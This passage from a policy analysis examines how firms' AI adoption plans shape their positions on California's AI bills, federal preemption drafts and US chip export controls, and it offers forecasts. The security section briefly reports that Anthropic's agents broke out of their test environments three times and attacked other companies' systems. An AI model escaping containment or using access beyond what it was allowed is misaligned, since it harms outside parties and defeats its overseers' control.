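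The AI plans better explain two narrower requests, the exemption from record-keeping and the easier registration of films with AI-generated parts, because neither would help a studio much if it did not expect to use AI.

At most, the record supports the claim that AI plans shaped some of what the studios asked for. It doesn't show that those plans led the studios to ask for no new copyright law.

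### AB 412 as a hard case

By June 2026, AB 412 had exemptions much like those the MPA had asked for on the studios' behalf in 2023. If a carve-out is enough to get a copyright owner that uses AI to support a strict rule, the MPA should have backed the bill, but there is no record that it did.

Its absence from the committee lists is weak evidence, because supporters often drop off these lists, apparently when they don't write in again. CalMatters reproduces the list for the first Assembly hearing in March 2025, which has nine organisations in support. Only four of them were still on the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list in June 2026, and all four had sponsored the bill at some point. The other five included the National Writers Union and the Songwriters of North America, which probably still care about copyright. The Digital Media Licensing Association was also missing, although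 it had sent the Senate a letter of support in July 2025.

Opponents were listed much more consistently than supporters. Of the 15 organisations that opposed the bill in March 2025, 13 were still listed in June 2026, probably because many of them signed joint letters. The MPA's absence is therefore better evidence that it did not openly oppose AB 412 than that it did not support it. But the MPA was also missing from the first list, when a keen supporter would most likely have signed up.

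The MPA may also have kept quiet because its members disagreed. The bill's opponents acknowledged this problem in a joint letter, writing that they wanted fairness "rather than favoring one side over the other within our membership". But the Software & Information Industry Association opposed the bill even though its members include both publishers and AI developers.

If disagreement had silenced the MPA, some studios would likely have lobbied under their own names. None of the major studios is on either list, although Phantom Four Films, a small production company, supported the bill in 2026. The major studios' absence suggests that they did not care much about AB 412.

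Like Amazon, Universal's owner, Comcast, belongs to a group on the other side. That group, CalBroadband, represents the state's cable industry and opposed the bill even though the June 2026 text protected cable companies from liability for other people's content. A parent company's membership in an opposing group gives a studio a reason to stay out of the fight, but it doesn't show what the film executives thought.

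The exemptions may also have been too narrow to win anyone over. AB 412 is evidence against the simple idea that an exemption wins the support of copyright owners who use AI, but it isn't decisive, because the studios could sue without the bill's help.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would follow individual companies over time. A researcher would need to:

1. measure each company's planned and actual AI use each year, from investments, contracts and job advertisements;
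2. record what the company itself asked for on the same question each year, with coders who do not know how much AI it uses;
3. compare companies in one industry that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late.

If AI plans soften positions, early adopters should change first, and late adopters should keep their positions until their own plans change. Tran and colleagues have shown that software can process comments on this scale. Their language model identified sentences with citations fairly reliably when they checked it against human annotation. Classifying what a comment asks for is harder, because a request for "clarity" can mean many things.

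Even this would not rule out that companies choose AI projects based on the rules they expect. DuPont's substitutes for CFCs raised the same difficulty. Researchers could address it by looking for a sudden change in how useful AI is that had nothing to do with regulation, such as the release of a much better video model. A studio that makes mostly animation and effects-heavy films would gain more from that model than a broadcaster of live sport. If the studio's requests then became milder and the broadcaster's did not, the studio's expected use of AI would be the most likely cause.

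Internal documents would be more direct evidence. Minutes of the MPA's policy meetings, for example, would show who argued for what. Lawsuits sometimes make such documents public, as they did with the tobacco companies. An AI developer sued by a studio would clearly want to know how the studio itself uses AI. But courts often let companies keep sensitive business documents confidential.

California's lobbying reports also offer an easy way to investigate the MPA's silence on AB 412. Organisations that employ lobbyists must report each quarter which bills they lobbied on, though not which side they took. If several studios listed AB 412, the silence would suggest disagreement among MPA members or private bargaining. If none did, the studios probably thought the bill wasn't worth the effort.

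## What does the pattern predict for rules on the most powerful AI models?

Frontier safety rules apply to a handful of developers. Banks, hospitals and film studios buy from those developers, so if planned use drives their positions, they should object to these rules far less than to rules on their own use of AI. The lists of supporters and opponents for California's frontier bills only partly fit this prediction. Most incumbent industries stayed silent on the bills, but those that took a side opposed them.

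### What follows from buying AI

Rules on the most powerful AI models affect the companies that use them mainly through the models' price. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends $20 million a year on testing and reporting and passes on the whole cost. Its prices rise by 0.2%, and a bank that spends $50 million a year on its models pays $100,000 more. At costs like these, the bank would have little reason to lobby against the rule. It would also have little reason to support it, because the rule would bring it no licence fees and would not hurt its rivals.

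The bank has more reason to oppose duties on deployers, because it would have to carry them out itself. A company that works in many states would also rather follow one national rule than a different one in each.

Access may matter more than price. A 0.2% price rise is trivial, but if a regulator stops a model's release, the bank cannot buy it at all. Deployers will therefore probably worry more about a regulator's power to block a model than about reporting duties.

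Silence is weak evidence, since a company that had never heard of a bill would also be silent. Companies that did speak are more informative, because their objections can show which rules they oppose and whether they fight rules on AI use harder than rules on the most powerful models.

### Who took sides on SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated frontier models directly. According to staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the version before them that summer covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as any model of the time, and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to assess the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed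 an unreasonable risk, and from 2028 they would have needed outside audits.

A company that bought a model and trained it further would have become responsible for it only after using 3 × 10^25 operations of its own. The staff doubted that this threshold made sense for safety, because OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after roughly 200,000 tokens of extra training. GPT-4 reportedly learned from 65 million times as many tokens. But the threshold suited deployers very well, because a bank that adapted a model to its own documents would never have come close to it.

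So the bill required almost nothing of deployers, and the explanation predicts that they would accept it. The staff listed 39 supporters, mostly AI safety organisations and start-ups, along with the state council of the Service Employees International Union. None was a trade group for an incumbent industry. There were 21 opponents, two of which would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill.

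| Opponents | SB 1047 (mid-2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology groups | 7 | 5 |
| General business groups | 5 | 2 |
| Other industries | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |

A few groups could go in more than one row, such as the California Manufacturers and Technology Association, which is listed under other industries. The rest of that row consists of groups for national advertisers, fuel retailers, title insurers, market researchers, life-science companies and suppliers of roadwork barriers, plus an insurance claims administrator and a managed-care company. The main trade groups for banks, hospitals, power companies, film studios, record labels and book publishers do not appear on either side.

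The explanation predicts fewer than nine industry opponents. But the companies that supply roadwork barriers probably had no view on frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote for a coalition of trade associations, and some groups may sign its letters routinely. The life-science companies are a more interesting case because they might well want to train strong models further on biological data.

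The coalition's arguments fit the explanation better than its membership does. CalChamber (2024) argued in April that AI safety was a federal matter. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators in August, again asked for a national approach. It also made an argument about access, warning that the effects would "flow downstream" to start-ups that could not build on the most capable models and to small businesses that use AI to stay competitive. Most of the alert, however, is about developers' costs, including their liability for what others do with a model. It also objects to requiring developers to be able to shut a model down.

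The Chamber of Progress, a technology group, made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would entrench the largest developers. It said the bill favoured models built on existing ones, which would leave fewer independent models to choose from. Deployers worried about depending on one supplier might share this concern, but no bank or hospital group raised it.

### What changed with SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put lighter duties on the same developers. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) sets them out:

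- A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- Any frontier developer must publish a report before it deploys a new model.
- Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.
- A violation by a large developer can cost up to $1 million.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill did not require outside audits or ban the release of a risky model.

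In April 2025, before the bill had these duties, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it. By September the bill had eight opponents, all of which had also opposed SB 1047. Only one, the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, came from an industry outside technology. Eight other groups from outside technology that had opposed SB 1047, including the manufacturers and the life-science companies, were no longer among the opponents. This suggests that the remaining industry opposition to frontier rules came mostly from technology companies.

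None of the eight became a supporter, though. The 48 supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, ironworkers and the University of California, but no trade group for an incumbent industry. Banks want more information from AI vendors, but they want it to satisfy their examiners. A disclosure law that produces reports on whether a model might help someone make a weapon is of little use for that.

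Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems.

Incumbents have resisted rules on how AI is used more stubbornly. For example, CalChamber (2026) said the original version of AB 1979, a 2026 California bill on AI tools in health care, would have banned such tools. It dropped its opposition only after legislators removed what it called burdensome oversight requirements and softened the liability provisions. As an opponent, CalChamber may have overstated how strict the original was, but the sequence is what one would expect from companies that want a rule narrowed.

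### Actors and studios

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in September 2024, according to *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). Hollywood actors and other celebrities sent their own letter urging him to sign. They thanked him for having just signed the two bills on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA had promoted, but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists".

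The Motion Picture Association bargained over the two replica bills. *Lawmakers await Gavin Newsom's signature on AI legislation* reports that the association, after earlier opposition, was neutral on both by the time they reached Newsom. It was not on the list of supporters or the list of opponents for SB 1047.

The explanation predicts this split between workers and employers. But SB 1047 would not have affected what a studio could do with an actor's face, so job protection explains the union's support only indirectly. The signatories may have meant what they wrote and feared an AI disaster for the same reasons as anyone else. SAG-AFTRA was also missing from SB 53's list of supporters a year later, although the state labour federation was on it.

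### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish safety plans and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Unlike California's committees, New York does not publish lists of a bill's supporters and opponents. A count of the industries for and against the RAISE Act would have to start with its bill jacket, the file that holds letters to the governor about the bill.

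Unusually, the Act puts its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. A New York bank and its AI supplier will therefore answer to the same department. The Consumer Bankers Association sought something similar in 2025, when it asked for federal regulators to examine vendors' work for banks.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. The code is for developers, so the signatures are not evidence of deployers' positions.

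The European chief executives' open letter of the same month is stronger evidence, and it counts against the explanation. Airbus, ASML and BNP Paribas mostly buy general-purpose models, yet the pause they asked for also covered the rules on those models. If deployers were content for their suppliers to carry duties, these companies would have had no need to ask for a pause in those rules. The head of the developer Mistral also signed, so the request may have been a compromise among the signatories. The companies may instead have feared that American developers would keep their best models out of Europe, which would make the letter another argument about access.

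### The fight over federal preemption

In 2025 House Republicans attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who sponsored the amendment to remove it, wanted states to be able to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. So federal preemption of state AI laws could have hurt the music industry, even though banks and film studios had requested preemption in their own fields.

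The next serious attempt at preemption came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected too. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

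In principle, this is close to what a deployer should want, because the duties fall on developers and one national rule applies to everyone. But a bank has little to fear from state laws on AI development and cares more about those on AI use, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions. Another example is California's SB 947, a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, 2026). If the preemption covers only development, incumbents gain much less from the draft than developers do.

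Another part of the draft may matter more to them. It would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That act legally protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other, which banks and power companies have good reason to do.

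By mid-September, Senate negotiators had a tougher draft. It would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), who draws on a Reuters report. Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress at the time, so neither draft is certain to advance.

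These drafts test whether the groups that fought state laws on the ground that AI safety was a federal matter will accept federal rules. CalChamber could make that argument in 2024 without risk, because no federal bill with real duties was close to passing. If it and its allies now oppose the federal duties too, the argument was probably a way to avoid any rule.

### What the security events of 2026 changed

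Rules on frontier models had offered deployers almost no benefit, but AI-assisted hacking may have changed that. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, reports that the newest models can find serious vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them without human help. The same abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner.

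Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model until April 2026 to allow more work on cyber defence. The model then exposed thousands of severe vulnerabilities in widely used operating systems. By August, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had on three occasions broken out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) treated this as a warning to banks that were adopting the same technology. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) reported that by September banks were preparing for coordinated attacks by groups of AI agents.

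Supervisors mostly responded by putting duties on the banks. In July the European Central Bank gave banks, including the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, until 31 October to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). By October regulators elsewhere were also increasing their scrutiny, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*. Japanese regulators urged financial institutions to strengthen their defences (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*). If deployers have to pay to defend themselves against frontier models, they have a reason to want developers to do more before release.

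Some bank chiefs are angry with AI developers. At an event in November, JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). The fullest account, *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says the heads of two other large banks privately shared Dimon's resentment. It also says an executive at a large American bank expected the cost of updating its systems to exceed the savings the bank had promised from AI.

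Much of that cost comes from replacing encryption that AI may help to break. Boston Consulting Group estimated that the change would cost banks worldwide about $12 billion on their original timetable and $25 billion if they had to rush. Only 8% of EU banks have a plan for the switch.

The $13 billion difference gives a rough idea of what earlier warning could be worth to banks, far more than the $100,000 in the earlier example. A testing rule would provide only part of that value, because it would not bind foreign developers, who might find the same weaknesses, and it could not make a weakness disappear once someone had found it.

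Testing could also hurt the banks. One chief executive said that the bank had moved to cheaper models in almost every part of its business, except for defending against the weaknesses that the frontier labs had exposed. The bank wants the strongest models tested because of the security risk, but it also needs them to defend itself against that risk. If a regulator held a model back from everyone, the bank would avoid the threat from that model but couldn't use it for defence. A staged release would suit the bank best, with banks and other likely targets getting the model before the public does.

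### What incumbents have asked for since September

Executives' anger at AI developers has not yet become a clear demand for stricter law. The complaints came from individuals, most of them anonymous, and were more about the cost of defence than the rules for releasing a model. Dimon's coalition on AI risk is voluntary, and the pre-release checkpoint that the White House has been preparing for the most powerful models may be too. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests banks could treat the checkpoint as a seal of inspection. That would suit them, since they could show it to their examiners and someone else would do the testing.

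Hospitals have moved in a similar direction. In August the health-care coalition CHAI set up a group to write playbooks for using frontier models and defending against them (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). In October the American Hospital Association sent the Food and Drug Administration recommendations on generative AI in medical devices (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*). These recommendations concerned products that hospitals buy and did not address what a developer must do before releasing a model.

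The call for stricter law came instead from officials, the state attorneys general whose September warning to Congress Pape reported.

### Forecasts for named bills

The forecasts below run to the end of 2027. If Congress does not pass the two federal drafts before its term ends in January, the forecasts apply to any successor with the same main provisions.

| Bill | Forecast | What would refute it |
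|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | National bank trade groups support preemption, ask Congress to extend it to state laws on the use of AI, and leave the audits of developers alone | One of them asks Congress to drop or weaken the audits |
| Senate draft with the power to block models | Bank or utility groups that comment on the power ask for early access to blocked models for cyber defence | They endorse the power and ask for nothing on access |
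| SB 53, if legislators add audits or a power to stop a release | The state's bankers and hospitals and the Motion Picture Association stay off the list of opponents | Any of the three registers as an opponent |
| RAISE Act | Banks and insurers ask New York not to extend it to companies that adapt a model, but do not ask for repeal | A major bank or insurance group asks for repeal |
| A successor to SB 947 | More than nine industry groups from outside technology oppose it | Nine or fewer do |

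The forecast about audits is probably the most reliable, because audits of four developers would cost a bank almost nothing. The forecast about blocked models is the least certain, since bank groups may decide that publicly asking for privileged access would look bad.

The security events make it harder to forecast whether, by the end of 2027, a national trade group for banks, hospitals or utilities will formally support compulsory testing of frontier models before release. The chance is perhaps even. Which group does so first would help to show whether AI plans or fear of attack has more influence. If AI plans matter more, the first should come from the industries that use the strongest models least. If fear of attack matters more, the most heavily attacked industries should move first, however much AI they use. Banks are heavy users and frequent targets, so early support from them would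 be good evidence that fear of attack had outweighed their AI plans.

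## What does it predict for controls on AI chips and computing power?

Most banks and hospitals rent AI from cloud companies and don't buy advanced chips, so chip controls should matter to them even less than rules on developers. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, and the cloud companies that buy the chips and rent out their use have a lot at stake. Their disputes are weak evidence about whether older industries soften their positions, but they do test the reasoning behind the explanation, that a company's position on a rule depends on what it stands to gain or lose from it.

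### How the controls work

The oldest tool is the export licence. A company that wants to ship an advanced chip to China needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. If officials refuse, the chip maker loses the sale, possibly to a foreign competitor.

Lawmakers can add the condition that American buyers come first. The chip maker may then export only what those buyers have turned down.

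Location checks would help catch chips that smugglers divert after a legal sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, would require companies to track advanced chips abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft could allow inspections, statements by the companies, or a "ping", in which a chip signals its location when it comes online. Officials could check a ping by timing it. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 1,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away.

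None of this stops a Chinese company from renting time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, because the licence applies to the chip and the company imports nothing. The Bureau has held since 2009 that its powers do not cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. IAPS estimates that renting could raise China's computing power by at least 60% in 2026. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tougher policy on China, wants the law to cover remote access and to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, much as banks must.

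### Why scarcity matters

Suppose that a chip maker can produce 100 chips, American buyers want 90 and Chinese buyers want 30. With no rule, the maker might share out the chips in proportion, so that American buyers got 75. Now suppose instead that it can produce 150, more than anyone wants:

| | No rule | American buyers first | Ban on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage: chips for American buyers | 75 | 90 | 90 |
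| Shortage: total sales | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Glut: chips for American buyers | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Glut: total sales | 120 | 120 | 90 |

In the shortage, priority gives American buyers 15 more chips, and the maker loses no sales. In the glut, priority gives them no extra chips. Under a ban, the maker loses 10 sales in the shortage and 30 in the glut. If American buyers wanted 100 chips or more, the maker would lose no sales from a ban during the shortage.

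The numbers are invented and leave out prices. Chinese customers push up the price by bidding for scarce chips, so the maker earns less without them even if it sells every chip. It may also lose those customers permanently. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip makers' trade group, warned that customers abroad would turn to foreign competitors if American supply looked unreliable.

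Cloud companies can gain or lose, depending on where their data centres are. A chip for a data centre in Virginia is a domestic purchase and gets priority, but a chip for the same company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates is an export, so the company needs an exemption to avoid the restrictions on foreign buyers.

### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana tried to put American buyers first through the GAIN AI Act, an amendment to the annual defence bill. The name stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* and other summaries describe roughly this procedure:

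1. A chip maker that wants an export licence first offers the chips to American buyers.
2. It certifies that no American buyer is still waiting for them and that the export will not disrupt domestic supply.
3. If it cannot certify this, officials presume that they should refuse the licence.

The first draft of the bill gave American buyers priority over buyers in allied countries too, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The House version, from 31 October, gave American buyers priority only over buyers in "countries of concern", such as China.

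Like the studios' request on training records, an exemption in the House version closely matched some companies' plans. According to Digital Policy Alert's *GAIN AI Act of 2025 (HR5885) introduced to House of Representatives*, certain licence requirements would not apply to chips sent abroad that stayed under the control of a "trusted" American company. A large cloud company could therefore equip its own foreign data centres with less paperwork while its Chinese rivals waited.

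The text published by the U.S. Congress also barred officials from choosing between American buyers who wanted the same chips. The seller would then choose, and would probably serve its largest customers first. This clause makes the Act less likely to help start-ups and universities, which supporters said it would do.

### Who backed it and what happened

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act and Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters could not immediately verify. The AI developer Anthropic also backed the Act, while Meta and Google took no position.

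Microsoft and Amazon fit the example. They buy huge numbers of chips, and investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reports that they liked the exemption. Amazon may have kept its support private because it depends on Nvidia for supply.

Google's neutrality is also easy to explain, since it designs its own AI chips and needs Nvidia less. Meta is harder to explain because it bought many Nvidia chips for its own products, so it had a lot to gain in a shortage. The exemption was less valuable to Meta because it had no cloud business abroad in 2025, but the explanation would still have predicted mild support.

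The two sides disagreed about whether there was a shortage, and each took the view that suited its case. Nvidia denied any meaningful scarcity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a non-profit that campaigned for the Act, called this false and wrote that American orders should come first while capacity was limited. Microsoft's support is weak evidence for a shortage, because a company that could already buy every chip it wanted would gain only the exemption.

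The Senate passed its defence bill on 9 October 2025 with the GAIN AI Act in it. The House version and the final bill that December left it out. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story in *Transport Topics*, described the result as a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Senator Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, arguing that it would undermine the administration's strategy of selling American technology around the world, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). We therefore can't tell from the outcome how much Nvidia's lobbying achieved.

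### Microsoft and the diffusion rule

Microsoft had opposed a different limit on chip exports earlier the same year, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule let eighteen close allies buy chips freely, let countries such as China buy almost none, and capped purchases by the rest. A large American cloud company could get general permission to build data centers in capped countries only if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one capped country.

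Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle attacked the rule. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new Trump administration to lift the limits on the middle group. Anthropic, which did not run a cloud business abroad, supported the rule and wanted parts of it tightened. According to American Action Forum, the administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, because it was concerned that the rule would hold back American innovation.

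CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* likens the GAIN AI Act to the diffusion rule, yet Microsoft opposed the rule and supported the Act within about seven months. Its plans for AI had probably not changed much in that time. But the diffusion rule counted Microsoft's own overseas data centres against a limit, whereas the GAIN AI Act promised it more chips at home and, in the House text, easier exports to data centres it controlled. A company can therefore change sides on export controls when the restrictions fall on someone else.

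### Chip sales to China and the bills of 2026

By late 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia's H200 chip into China case by case, but not its more powerful Blackwell chips. According to Lawfare, China was holding back imports of the chips the US had approved. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

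In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang returned within weeks, after President Trump vouched for him. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes calls from both parties for tighter limits.

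Congress already had the bills. The three with the best prospects were:

- **the AI Overwatch Act**, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences;
- **the Chip Security Act**, on location checks;
- **the MATCH Act**, which would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines in China.

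The AI Overwatch Act also revived the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Under the version that FDD Action endorsed in April 2026, the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports to adversaries would not reduce the supply available to American customers.

All three bills still faced significant opposition in the technology industry in July 2026, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office republished. Nvidia was the biggest opponent of the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, according to a former congressional aide whom Reuters cites in *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026).

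Nvidia's view of location checks was milder in private than its trade group's was in public. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the checks, though never in writing. A trade association may therefore call a rule technically impossible when its largest member doesn't believe that.

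PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. Banks, recalling the $5 million, asked him, "now you're saying you're for it?" Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

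If Nvidia has softened its opposition, there are at least two possible reasons. A ban costs it less now that it expects little revenue from China, as the explanation would predict. The scandal also made the bills much harder to fight. The timing suggests the scandal was the reason, since the former aide was still describing Nvidia as the main opponent when the news broke.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last needed to put them in the defence bill. A few days later the bill had still not passed, and Banks was urging the Senate to act. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on sales of the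 most advanced chips to China and 36% opposed them.

### Two cloud companies on renting

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control cloud access to chips the way it already controls the chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Oracle fought the Senate version. In June its executive vice president, Glueck (2026), argued in *How we win* that the bill would shut American cloud companies out of 30% to 45% of the world market and hand it to China's Huawei. Glueck complained that Oracle could not serve a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore but could serve the same customer in Virginia. One would expect this objection from a company with a lot of foreign business to lose. Glueck also described the bill as a ban on all cloud services for Chinese customers, but Latham & Watkins describe the House version as a grant of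 authority that the Commerce Department might use far more narrowly.

Microsoft has asked the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Brad Smith was due to renew that call on 8 December, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Screening is largely a fixed cost, so it would burden a small cloud company more than Microsoft, as in Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. The duty would also protect Microsoft from competitors who take customers it has turned away. Microsoft may be worried about security as well.

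The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a company that screens a customer can still serve it if the check finds nothing, whereas the remote access bill would let the Commerce Department forbid the sale. A milder bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would only let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

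Microsoft and Oracle both belong to the Business Software Alliance (BSA). The priorities BSA sent to Congress for the 2027 defence bill covered commercial technology, modernisation, regulatory burdens, cybersecurity and quantum technology, but not chip controls. An association whose members disagree about chip controls would probably leave them out, though BSA may have thought they were an issue for chip makers.

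The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include both Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in September 2025 against burdensome restrictions on chip exports and on access to American clouds (ITI, 2025). It said its letter gave its members' collective opinion, though Microsoft was supporting the GAIN AI Act at about the same time. So disagreement among members does not always keep a trade association quiet, as the Software & Information Industry Association had shown on AB 412.

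### Banks, car makers, telephone companies and utilities

Reporters covering the GAIN AI Act named no bank, car maker, telephone company or utility among its supporters and opponents. The witnesses at a U.S. Senate committee hearing on AI in May 2025 came from OpenAI, the chip maker AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft. This is only weak evidence that other industries were silent, because reporters and committees look for the companies with the most at stake, and a letter from a car makers' trade group could easily go unnoticed.

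If these industries did stay out, their small stake would explain it. Suppose a rule lowers US chip prices by 5%, and chips make up half the cost of AI services. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI models would save $1.25 million if its suppliers passed on the whole saving. A cloud company that buys $50 billion of chips would save $2.5 billion, or 2,000 times as much. The bank also has no overseas data centres full of rented chips to protect.

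Some of the four industries have more at stake in chip controls than others. Foreign telephone companies have started to build their own AI data centres. Deutsche Telekom, for example, announced one in Munich in 2025 that would run on Nvidia chips. Under the first draft of the GAIN AI Act, the company would have had to wait behind American buyers for those chips. American utilities might gain from a rule that kept more chips in the United States, since data centres use a lot of electricity.

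Car makers have a reason to want milder controls because retaliation could disrupt their supply of parts, a concern that has little to do with their AI plans. In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Car makers around the world ran short of parts. The MATCH Act could provoke similar retaliation. The exporters in Milner's study opposed trade barriers for much the same reason.

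### What a shortage or a glut would do

A chip shortage would probably bring back the coalition behind the GAIN AI Act. If American buyers are waiting longer for chips in 2027 than in 2026, and Congress considers a new bill that gives them priority and exempts their overseas data centres, there is perhaps an 80% chance that Microsoft or Amazon will publicly support it. Neither is likely to support a bill without the exemption. If both supported a bill that limited their own overseas data centres, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

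A chip glut would split the coalition. Cloud companies would gain nothing from domestic priority, so they should stop asking for it. Nvidia would lose a sale for every chip it could not ship to China, instead of selling it to another buyer, and would have more reason to oppose a ban or ask Congress not to renew one. Cloud companies with idle chips abroad would want to rent them to Chinese customers, so at least one more large cloud company should join Oracle in opposing limits on remote access. If Microsoft campaigned for domestic priority while chips were plentiful, security or the exemption probably mattered more to it than supply.

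Other forecasts, which run to the end of 2027, do not depend on how scarce chips are:

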